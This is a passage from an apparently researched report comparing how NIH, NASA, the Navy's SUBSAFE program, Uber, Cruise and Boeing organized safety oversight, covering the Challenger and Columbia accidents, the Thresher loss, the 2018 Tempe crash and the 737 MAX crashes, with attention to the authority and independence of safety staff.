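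The local committees gained power over time. From the end of 1978, each needed at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) required both the local committee and NIH to approve some experiments before they began.

### Grants, and the firms that didn't need them

The guidelines were not law, but NIH could end the funding of anyone who broke them. Voluntary agreements had a mixed record. Berg and Singer report that everyone observed the 1974 pause. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with hybrids of SV40 and other viruses, demanded that outside scientists sign an agreement on precautions before receiving his viruses. The biohazards committee that NIH set up for its own laboratories in 1972 backed him, but several scientists signed the agreement and then broke it. Fredrickson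 thought the Asilomar agreements were also weakening by the spring of 1976.

At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but a private company with no federal money could legally ignore them. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to close this gap. None reached the floor of either house, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

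A few states and towns passed laws of their own. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents investigated. The board included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

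Elsewhere, companies could choose whether to comply. In January 1980 NIH opened a formal scheme for voluntary compliance, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983. Companies also sought NIH's permission to make insulin and other proteins in volumes above ten liters. NIH therefore reviewed the first commercial product before it went on sale, but only because companies had agreed to seek its permission.

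### Loosening the rules

There were early reasons to doubt that escaped bacteria would do much harm. Foreign DNA usually makes a bacterium grow more slowly. NIH calculated in 1976 that if a modified strain made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one in a million within 207 generations. At about an hour per generation, that is little more than a week. The calculation doesn't cover genes that help a bacterium survive, such as those for antibiotic resistance, which was one reason to restrict them.

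In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen. NIH's advisory committee had already started revising the guidelines, but the new version didn't take effect until 2 January 1979. The original guidelines had no procedure for amending them. Revising them required public hearings, environmental assessments and review by government lawyers, while NIH also had to defend itself in court. One plaintiff sued to block an experiment NIH had designed to measure the risk.

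The 1979 rules exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and set out a procedure for further changes. NIH then revised them roughly every three months. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated and that students at good high schools were doing them.

### Were the precautions excessive?

Berg and Singer think the caution had good results. Scientists avoided a restrictive national law, and officials were willing to relax the rules as knowledge grew. Fredrickson called the beginnings honorable but thought they led to a "dangerous overreaction" that obstructed research. Berg was less sure at the height of the dispute. According to Distillations, he told a television interviewer in March 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it over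 again.

The hazard never appeared. Containment is probably not the reason, because scientists have since run millions of experiments, many of them under loose rules or none. Talbot, also an NIH official, concluded in 1983 that scientists had initially overestimated the danger.

Some evidence for a lower estimate was already available at Asilomar. Two British bacteriologists presented results suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked the members of a working group which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Fredrickson later regretted that experts on infection had such a small part in writing the guidelines. If more of them had been involved, the first rules might have been less strict but just as careful.

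The 1974 pause affected two kinds of experiment for about seven months, which seems a short wait to find out whether they were dangerous. Research was held back far more by the two and a half years in which NIH could barely change its guidelines. Much of the delay therefore came from making the rules hard to revise rather than from writing them early.

It is less clear whether the caution increased public trust. Lawsuits, hostile bills and the halt in Cambridge soon followed. Some of this might have happened anyway, and the reaction might have been worse if the public had learned of the worries from someone other than the scientists.

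### What Asilomar left out

The organizers limited the meeting to the danger of accidents. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the technique wisely on their own and that the public had to take part in the decision. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

Berg and Singer say they left out the ethics and law of deliberately altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still speculative. But the public was already widely discussing "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates.

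Deliberate misuse also got little attention, though the airtight cabinets that guard against carelessness can't stop a scientist from deliberately taking an organism out. NIH's 1976 statement gave misuse one paragraph and called the problem hypothetical. Within months of Asilomar, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, asked the US arms control agency whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and the agency replied that it did. The convention had come into force a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but it was a treaty between governments.

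### The five facts

- *Milestone:* the first recombinant DNA molecule, published in October 1972, and the first commercial product, approved in October 1982.
- *Lead:* minus 44 months over the first molecule and plus 76 months over the product, counting from the guidelines of June 1976. The NIH advisory committee started 20 months earlier.
- *Trigger:* scientists' worry about particular planned experiments, above all putting tumor-virus genes into gut bacteria. Recombinant DNA had injured nobody.
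- *Authority:* forbid, for research on NIH grants. Local committees could refuse to certify a laboratory, and private firms complied by choice.
- *Independence:* low. Biologists wrote the rules for their own field, NIH both funded and policed the research, and the first local committees needed no outside members.

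## Why did NASA keep rebuilding its safety office?

The biologists wrote their rules before anyone got hurt, whereas NASA made its three largest changes to its safety staff after astronauts died: three in a launch-pad fire in 1967, seven in the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and seven in the shuttle Columbia in 2003. But NASA founded its 1967 safety offices about 14 years before the shuttle first flew in April 1981, so something other than timing has to explain why they did so little to prevent the two shuttle accidents.

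### The launch-pad fire

On the evening of 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in their Apollo capsule on the launch pad for one of the last tests before their flight. A fire broke out and used up all the oxygen in the cabin in about 25 seconds, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident*. All three men died. The changes NASA listed afterwards included a new rule that any test in pure oxygen counted as hazardous.

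NASA also set up an Office of Flight Safety, with staff at headquarters and at the field centers that designed, tested and launched its spacecraft. The staff were to review design, manufacturing, testing and flight. NASA called the office independent of the flight program. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later disagreed, because the programs under review were still linked to the safety offices' funding. Funding had also tied NASA's earlier reliability office, which disappeared by 1963, to human spaceflight.

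According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, Congress was concerned about more than the mechanics of the fire. That summer, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (1967) set out the panel's duties and procedures in December. An Army engineer recalled in the oral history *Carroll H. Dunn* that NASA's head, James Webb, was "somewhat at a loss" to find outsiders for the panel who had run major projects.

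The panel began to review the shuttle in 1971, a decade before the shuttle flew. By 1974 the panel had broadened its reviews from safety alone to the management of NASA's programs. There is no sign that it ever examined the booster rocket joints whose failure destroyed Challenger.

### The safety staff nobody invited

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, heard many hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. It titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program".

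The evening before the launch, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made them. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the call, and the Mission Management Team, which made the key decisions during the countdown, had no safety representative.

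The Rogers Commission found that NASA had few safety staff. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their working hours and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality answered to the director of Science and Engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most of the safety groups answered to the managers who had to get shuttles ready to fly.

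NASA had let much of its earlier safety work lapse. It declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and managers seem to have concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety staff shrank as the number of flights grew. A Crew Safety Panel of astronauts, engineers and project managers met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but it effectively stopped in 1980, the year before the first flight. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that took over neither its members nor its work. NASA had expected to need the panel only until the flight tests ended.

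In 1983 the program also stopped requiring the centers to report most flight-safety problems and trends to the shuttle managers above them. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston submitted this change and later explained it as streamlining for the operational phase. None of the monthly problem lists that Marshall issued in 1984 and 1985 went to the program's managers at Johnson.

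### How damage to the O-rings became normal

Technicians at Kennedy assembled each shuttle booster, a steel tube almost 116 feet long, from four segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The rings were 0.28 inches thick, according to *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. If hot gas got past both rings, it could destroy the shuttle.

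The rings weren't supposed to burn, but on some flights hot gas reached them and ate part of the rubber away. NASA knew this for years and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls the process by which this came to seem reasonable the *normalization of deviance*. People repeatedly accept departures from what they had expected, until the departures become what they expect. She describes it roughly as follows:

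1. Engineers find damage after a flight. They study it, decide on a cause, make a repair or adjust a procedure, and judge that it is safe to fly again.
2. The next shuttle comes back with less damage or none. They conclude that they understood the problem.
3. Occasionally the damage is much worse than anyone predicted. But the circumstances look so unusual that a repeat seems unlikely.
4. Damage becomes frequent. By now a damaged ring shows that the booster is behaving as usual.
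5. Each safe return becomes a precedent. Anyone who wants to stop has to explain why this flight is different from the earlier ones that came home.

The O-ring record fits this quite well. During the shuttle's first nine flights, inspectors found damage or leaking gas in only one of the joints that technicians assembled at Kennedy. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, such joints had problems on more than half of the missions. Marshall's head of reliability and quality, whose office hadn't compiled these figures, told the Rogers Commission that, had anyone done so properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

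An example of the third step occurred in April 1985. Before the flight, engineers had projected that the first O-ring in a similar joint, at the booster's nozzle, would lose at most 0.070 inches, but it lost 0.171 inches. The backup ring lost eight times the predicted maximum. If the first ring in one of the joints between segments had exceeded its prediction by the same ratio, it would have lost 0.225 inches, or about four-fifths of its thickness.

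Marshall responded by placing a launch constraint, a formal reason not to launch, on the next six flights. But GAO found that before the accident, a project's own managers could lift such constraints. Marshall told nobody outside the center about this one, and all six flights went ahead.

NASA's attempt to reduce the erosion may have made it worse. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by pumping in gas, and NASA's head of space flight heard in July 1985 that raising the test pressure would minimize the erosion. But Marshall had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. The gas blew holes in the putty, which gave the flames a path to the rings. The Rogers Commission thought this was a likely cause of the damage.

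A safe return, like the safe run of the Chicago pile, is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. At least eight flights before Challenger's last came back with damage in the joints between booster segments. Suppose each had a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster, a risk no one would knowingly accept. All eight would still return safely about two times in three (0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.66). NASA's engineers could also examine the recovered boosters, but the number of safe returns seems to have persuaded people more than it should have.

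### Would a safety engineer on the call have helped?

The Rogers Commission thought that an effective safety organization could have prevented the Challenger accident, mainly by spotting the trend in O-ring damage. Vaughan is less confident that more of the usual checking would have worked. She told Columbia Magazine that she began her research expecting to find managers who broke the rules, but found that NASA had a clear decision process and followed it.

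She calls the obstacle *structural secrecy*. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but the safety staff relied on the project's engineers to tell them how serious a problem was, and couldn't run their own tests. The advisory panel was more independent, but it visited too rarely to catch problems that engineers didn't point out. Even NASA's formal pre-launch review, which was adversarial and open to everyone, worked from the project's analysis and so tended to endorse it.

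This makes it doubtful that one more person on the teleconference would have changed the outcome. Thiokol's engineers were already arguing against the launch, and they knew far more about the seals than a visitor from the safety office. The call lacked someone outside the project who could hold up the launch until the argument was settled. A safety engineer with that power might have made a difference even without expert knowledge of the seals.

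### The office of 1986

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office led by an associate administrator, one of NASA's most senior officials, who would report directly to the head of the agency. The office would have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programs.

NASA created the office in July 1986, a month after the commission reported. It abolished the Chief Engineer's office and put George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, in charge of the new one. At Marshall and Kennedy, NASA moved reliability and quality staff out of the engineering organizations and combined them with safety staff, under directors who reported to the head of each center. The agency's own safety and quality staff grew from 1,092 in 1986 to 1,314 in 1987, and NASA had authorized 1,424 for 1988, 30 percent more than in 1986.

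The changes also addressed the failures that led to Challenger. Safety officials could now impose launch constraints themselves, and a project could no longer quietly lift them. For parts whose failure could kill the crew, only the director of the whole shuttle program could lift a constraint, according to GAO. NASA built a shared database for problems and trends, and opened a confidential channel for employees and contractors who thought the usual ones had not worked. The commission wanted a new flight-safety panel to report to the shuttle's program manager, but NASA went further and had it report to Rodney.

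These were real powers, but the person who could overrule the safety staff was also responsible for flying the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later pointed out that Rodney's office also had no direct authority over the safety offices at the centers.

### Who paid the safety staff?

In 1990 GAO auditors checked whether NASA had built the independent organization the commission wanted. They thought the structure looked adequate on paper but the funding undermined it. The field centers' safety organizations had budgets of about $124 million that year. According to GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990), over 90 percent of this came from the project offices whose work the safety organizations checked and from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects.

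Marshall's safety organization, for example, had $13.4 million. Rodney's office contributed $1.1 million of it, earmarked for particular tasks. The other 92 percent came from the projects and their supervisors, and Marshall's safety officials had to negotiate with the projects over their share. At Johnson, safety officials said the space station project had given them far too little and then refused a request for more. Johnson's safety director wrote in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". He considered this the same arrangement NASA had before Challenger.

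The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrongly cites this audit as concluding that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organization. GAO was summarizing what the Rogers Commission had found in 1986. GAO's own, milder finding was that the funding created a risk, though the auditors knew of no case in which it had made the safety work less effective.

NASA declined to change the system. It argued that project managers should stay responsible for safety and might leave it to someone else if they no longer paid for it. It also said that competing for money forced safety staff to set priorities, and that a central budget would need many more administrators. Safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland agreed and reported no trouble with funding. All the other centers wanted a central budget, according to Johnson's safety director.

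NASA's first argument is a good one, since project managers shouldn't regard safety as another department's problem, but GAO answered it convincingly. NASA planned to spend over $500 million on safety and quality that year, and most of it paid contractors to make their own products safe. GAO was content for project managers to control that money. It wanted separate funding only for the people who checked the managers' work, who cost about one percent of NASA's research and development budget.

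### What lapsed in the 1990s

Funding rose after Challenger, but budget cuts followed, and NASA reduced its safety staff again. In 1996 it moved most shuttle operations to a single contractor. NASA's role shifted from inspecting the work, which it called "oversight", to reviewing measurements of it, which it called "insight". The agency dropped tens of thousands of points at which a government inspector had to check the hardware. That November, the advisory panel reviewed the contract and concluded that it hadn't created unacceptable risks.

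Three years later, after several close calls, NASA asked a team of experts to examine the shuttle. They warned that the program was using past success to justify more risk and that the safety organization wasn't independent enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought these problems remained in 2003. By then the shuttle's program manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had only one person on his safety staff.

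NASA also accumulated waivers. It kept a list of shuttle parts that didn't meet its design rules, and a part could fly only if managers waived the rule. In 2003 the list had 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

### Columbia

When Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles throughout the program's 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier, foam from the same area of the tank had hit a booster. Managers approved the next flight anyway, using reasoning that the head of Columbia's Mission Management Team called "lousy" in an email. Nobody mentioned the earlier strike at Columbia's readiness review.

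Engineers studying the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have proved that the shuttle was in danger, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the danger without them. They relied on a computer model meant for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam that hit Columbia, and the safety staff didn't question its use. On 1 February the damaged wing failed as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

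This time safety staff did attend the meetings. They sat on the team that assessed the debris and on the Mission Management Team, and they were in the room where engineers evaluated the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were "largely silent" in all three and blamed their dependence on the shuttle program. A NASA team that reviewed the board's findings wrote in *Organizational Structure* that the agency's safety and engineering organizations "lack authority and independence".

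The board also adopted Vaughan's account of how people come to accept damage. This is not fully independent confirmation, because she worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer. But the history of the foam separately supports her account. NASA came to accept damage from foam in almost the same way it had accepted damage to the O-rings, even though it had spent the 17 years since Challenger trying to learn from that accident.

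### A center for second opinions

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to change how it organized safety in two ways. First, headquarters would directly command the shuttle's safety staff, with its own money. Second, NASA would create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical rules, and it would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The Navy's submarine safety program already separated these duties in a similar way. The board expected people inside NASA to resist the changes.

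In July 2003, the month before the board reported these recommendations, NASA announced an Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley Research Center in Virginia. The center would draw on about 250 people from across the agency and report to Langley's director, according to Universe Today's *NASA Creates an Independent Safety Centre*, which reproduces NASA's announcement. Its policy would be the responsibility of Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief and a former astronaut who had been the first chairman of the flight-safety panel that NASA set up after Challenger.

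NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, promised that the center would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission". The plan was more modest. It included independent tests, hazard analysis, inspections, trend analysis and help with accident investigations, but gave the center no power to refuse a waiver or stop a launch. According to Vaughan, NASA discovered when the board published its report that the board had a different kind of authority in mind. The agency had to start designing a separate one, which many insiders disliked because it didn't fit their ideas about who should be accountable.

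Even so, the center addressed a weakness that the 1986 office had not. Part of its job was to review recurring problems that engineers had declared harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle program, and check whether the engineers were right. Safety staff who can test a wing panel themselves don't have to rely on the project's claims about its strength. Vaughan reasonably wondered whether the center would have enough influence to overturn judgments that NASA had held for years.

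NASA also reorganized its outside panel after all nine members and two consultants resigned in 2003, following criticism from the board and Congress. The panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would leave NASA and Congress free "to revitalize the Panel", SpaceNews reported. The panel switched to quarterly reports in 2004 and was still meeting in August 2026.

### Why the changes didn't hold

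NASA tended to reorganize its safety staff but avoid changing who controlled the money or made the final decision. After 1967 and again after 1986, it created safety offices with impressive titles and more people. Both times, the programs still provided most of the funding and could overrule the safety staff. When budgets tightened, the staff had little power to resist cuts.

NASA didn't control all of this. Vaughan stresses that the White House and Congress gave it ambitious goals, later including the space station, without enough money to meet them. Long runs of safe flights also made cuts look sensible. The Rogers Commission had put much of the blame on individual managers, so NASA replaced managers and rewrote procedures. Many of its people believed it had become a different agency.

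Calling the 1986 changes a failure may be too harsh. The shuttle flew 24 missions before the Challenger accident, then 87 more before the Columbia accident. Two accidents are far too few to show that the risk fell, and any drop could also have come from NASA's redesign of the booster joints. But as Vaughan notes, people looking back from a disaster rarely count the mistakes that a reform prevented.

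NASA's response to foam loss after 2003 similarly hints that the new center may have helped. When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, a large piece of foam fell from another part of the tank. According to BTW Media, NASA stopped flying and redesigned the tank again. In 2002, it had responded to a foam strike by approving the next launch. It is hard to know how much credit the new center deserves, since an agency that has just lost a crew may well be careful however it is organized.

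### The five facts

| | Safety offices, 1967 | Associate administrator's office, 1986 | Engineering and Safety Center, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Milestone* | First American in space, May 1961; first shuttle flight, April 1981 | First shuttle flight, April 1981 | First shuttle flight, April 1981 |
| *Lead* | Minus about 6 years over the first; plus about 14 years over the second | Minus 63 months | Minus 22 years |
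| *Trigger* | Three deaths in the Apollo fire, then pressure from Congress | Seven deaths in Challenger, then a presidential commission | Seven deaths in Columbia, and an inquiry that had not yet reported |
| *Authority* | Advise | Delay: safety staff could impose launch constraints, and the shuttle program's director could waive the most serious | Advise, with tests and analysis of its own |
| *Independence* | Low: the programs' money supported the offices, and by 1986 some answered to the managers they checked | Mixed: the head reported to NASA's administrator, but projects and their supervisors supplied over 90 percent of the field centers' safety budgets | Higher: it reported to the director of a research center outside the shuttle program |

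## What did submarines, self-driving cars and airliners change after people died?

The US Navy, Uber and Boeing all reorganized safety after fatal accidents, as NASA did, but they gave their safety staff different powers. A newly built or overhauled Navy submarine can't go to sea unless safety officials agree. Uber created a safety department separate from the people testing its self-driving cars, but sold its self-driving business about two years later. Boeing, which had employed safety staff for decades, brought them together under one vice president and a new board committee, but in January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of one of its new airliners.

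### The loss of the Thresher

USS Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. The Navy commissioned her in August 1961, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees the design and upkeep of Navy ships. On 10 April 1963 she sank during a deep test dive off Massachusetts, and all 129 people aboard died.

Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that this didn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that Thresher sailed with about 400 bad joints. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine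 room. Spray then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by using compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

The shipyard had therefore already found the likely fault, but the inspectors lacked the power to hold the ship while someone tested the other 2,855 joints.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go. In June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), and in December it issued the first certification rules. Until then it had no real doctrine on submarine safety, according to NAVSEA. It changed the rules 37 times before collecting them in a manual in 1974.

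### How a submarine gets its certificate

SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can recover if some gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

The certificate depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. This means records such as weld forms and pressure-test results, signed by the people who did the work. If the record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". As Sullivan describes it, certification works roughly like this:

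1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into the contract for building or overhauling the submarine.
2. Workers produce signed records as they go. The contractor and a Navy supervisor assigned to it each state formally that the work complies.
3. Auditors check a sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
4. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, assembles the documents. A separate technical authority, which sets the engineering rules, reviews them, and so does the submarine safety office.
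5. The program manager presents the package to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. If everyone agrees, the submarine can begin sea trials.
6. After the trials, officials review the submarine again before allowing it to operate without restrictions.

The program manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop the process until someone resolves their concern. Program managers also can't excuse their own submarines from a technical rule, because only the technical authority can grant a waiver. This comes close to a power to forbid. The separation isn't complete, though, because the safety office and the technical authority's representative both belong to the Navy's undersea warfare directorate, whose head signs the certificates for overhauled submarines.

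The Navy also has to keep each certificate valid. Anyone who opens a certified system must first get written authorization, and the people who approve, do and check the work all sign for it. Some parts must be reinspected at fixed intervals.

Besides auditing individual submarines, the Navy audits the organizations that work on them. Auditors visit shipyards, contractors, engineering offices and the fleet to review procedures and watch work in progress, and they also audit the headquarters that runs the program. In its slides, the Navy justifies these audits partly on the grounds that "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice" and partly by the pressure of cost and schedule.

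### Has SUBSAFE worked?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested the program wouldn't have saved it. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, a former chairman of the program's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy hadn't lost a certified submarine in the program's first 50 years.

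This is unlikely to be luck. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 17 submarines in those 50 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about one in a million. But the old rate averages very different vessels, including some from the First World War. Submarines probably became safer for other reasons too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE.

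The program also had problems in the 1980s. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of whether people were still following the rules. In September 1985 it made the submarine safety office an independent organization within the undersea warfare directorate, and the office's auditors soon found discrepancies. A group of senior experts then examined the whole program, which became more urgent after NASA lost the Challenger shuttle. They found that past success had made people complacent, and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements.

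NASA's engineers had come to accept O-ring damage in a similar way, but the Navy went looking for the problem and found it before another submarine sank. The Navy now plays staff a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing during their annual training.

The Navy's record was already good before the safety office became independent, 22 years into SUBSAFE, which makes it harder to say which part of the program deserves the credit. In those first 22 years, requiring evidence and auditing it may have mattered more than who the auditors reported to.

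### What Uber had before the crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car did.

Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop.

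Uber had programmed the software to then wait a second before acting, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking and the operator could take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software wasn't designed to use it just to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

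All of this made the human operator more important. But in the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

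Uber had reason to expect inattentive operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although its supervisors rarely looked at the in-car video. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Research on automation suggests that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails, so a long run of uneventful trips may have made the operators less attentive.

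The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team called System Safety. But the unit had no separate division for operational safety, no formal safety plan, and no safety manager except the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

Nobody at Uber had the sole job of assessing the combined risk of testing on public roads. This mattered because the decisions that left Herzberg unprotected involved both the car and its crew. It is easier to defend delaying the brakes when two people are watching the road, or having one operator when the car can brake for itself.

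### What Uber built, and what became of it

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. It reviewed its own practices and hired outside consultants to review its safety culture. By the time it resumed testing on 20 December 2018, it had created a safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. It moved operational safety and operator training from the operations department to the new one. Another new hire, from aviation, ran the operational safety team, which was independent of the people developing and testing the cars.

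Uber also put the second operator back, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. It limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The NTSB's account doesn't mention any rule that required managers to grant such a request or let the safety department veto a test.

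Some of the technical repairs took only a few months. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the company's own test of a crash it had already studied, so it gives little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation. But it does suggest that the engineers could fix the earlier software's failure.

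The organizational changes were slower. Uber planned a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding risks and checking that precautions work, and expected to finish it by 2024. The NTSB thought changes of this kind could bring the most lasting benefit. But Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in early 2021. The safety department therefore had little time to show results at Uber, and its effect would have been hard to judge anyway because the resumed tests were small. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that in April 2024 the agency closed its recommendation to complete the system.

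Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was at first more cautious than Uber, using two operators in each car when Uber had cut to one (Fortune, 2019). By 2023 it was running cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer, which Steve Kenner took up in February 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so the new safety function had even less time to work than Uber's.

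### A company that already had safety staff

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't overcome it. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare, steep climbs. During development, Boeing expanded what the software could do and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

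Boeing received a license in 2009 under which its own employees approve designs and inspect manufacturing on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These employees, who now number more than 1,000, had formal power to refuse approval about eight years before the MAX carried its first passengers in May 2017.

Boeing had been less keen on a safety management system. When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about requiring one, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". In 2015 it pledged to adopt one as part of a settlement with the FAA.

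In August 2019 Boeing's directors approved a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of the company's products. Its chairman, Edmund Giambastiani, was a retired admiral who had spent his career in nuclear submarines (Boeing, 2019). On 30 September the company announced a Product and Services Safety organization, which combined teams from several parts of the business. The new organization would review all aspects of product safety, investigate employees' anonymous concerns and cases of undue pressure, oversee accident investigation, and take charge of the employees who act for the FAA (Boeing, 2019).

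The new vice president, Beth Pasztor, reported to both the board's committee and the chief engineer. She had previously run safety, security and compliance for Boeing's commercial airplanes, so the change was largely a reorganization of existing safety staff. It gave them a direct route to the board, which is valuable if managers ignore a warning. But Boeing didn't announce any new power for the organization to stop a design or a delivery.

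### What later inquiries found at Boeing

In 2020 Congress ordered an independent expert review of companies with licenses like Boeing's. The experts read over 4,000 pages and held more than 250 interviews. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024.

The experts found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the employees who act for the FAA. In 2021 it separated the administration of those employees from the design engineers and business units. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Some of the engineers who act for the FAA had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The experts also learned that a manager might have to investigate a complaint from within their own reporting chain.

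Boeing had opened a confidential reporting system in 2019, but many employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The experts couldn't confirm that managers recorded those concerns or dealt with them systematically. They also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. It made up a third of a component worth 15 percent of the target, or five of the 116 points that Boeing awarded.

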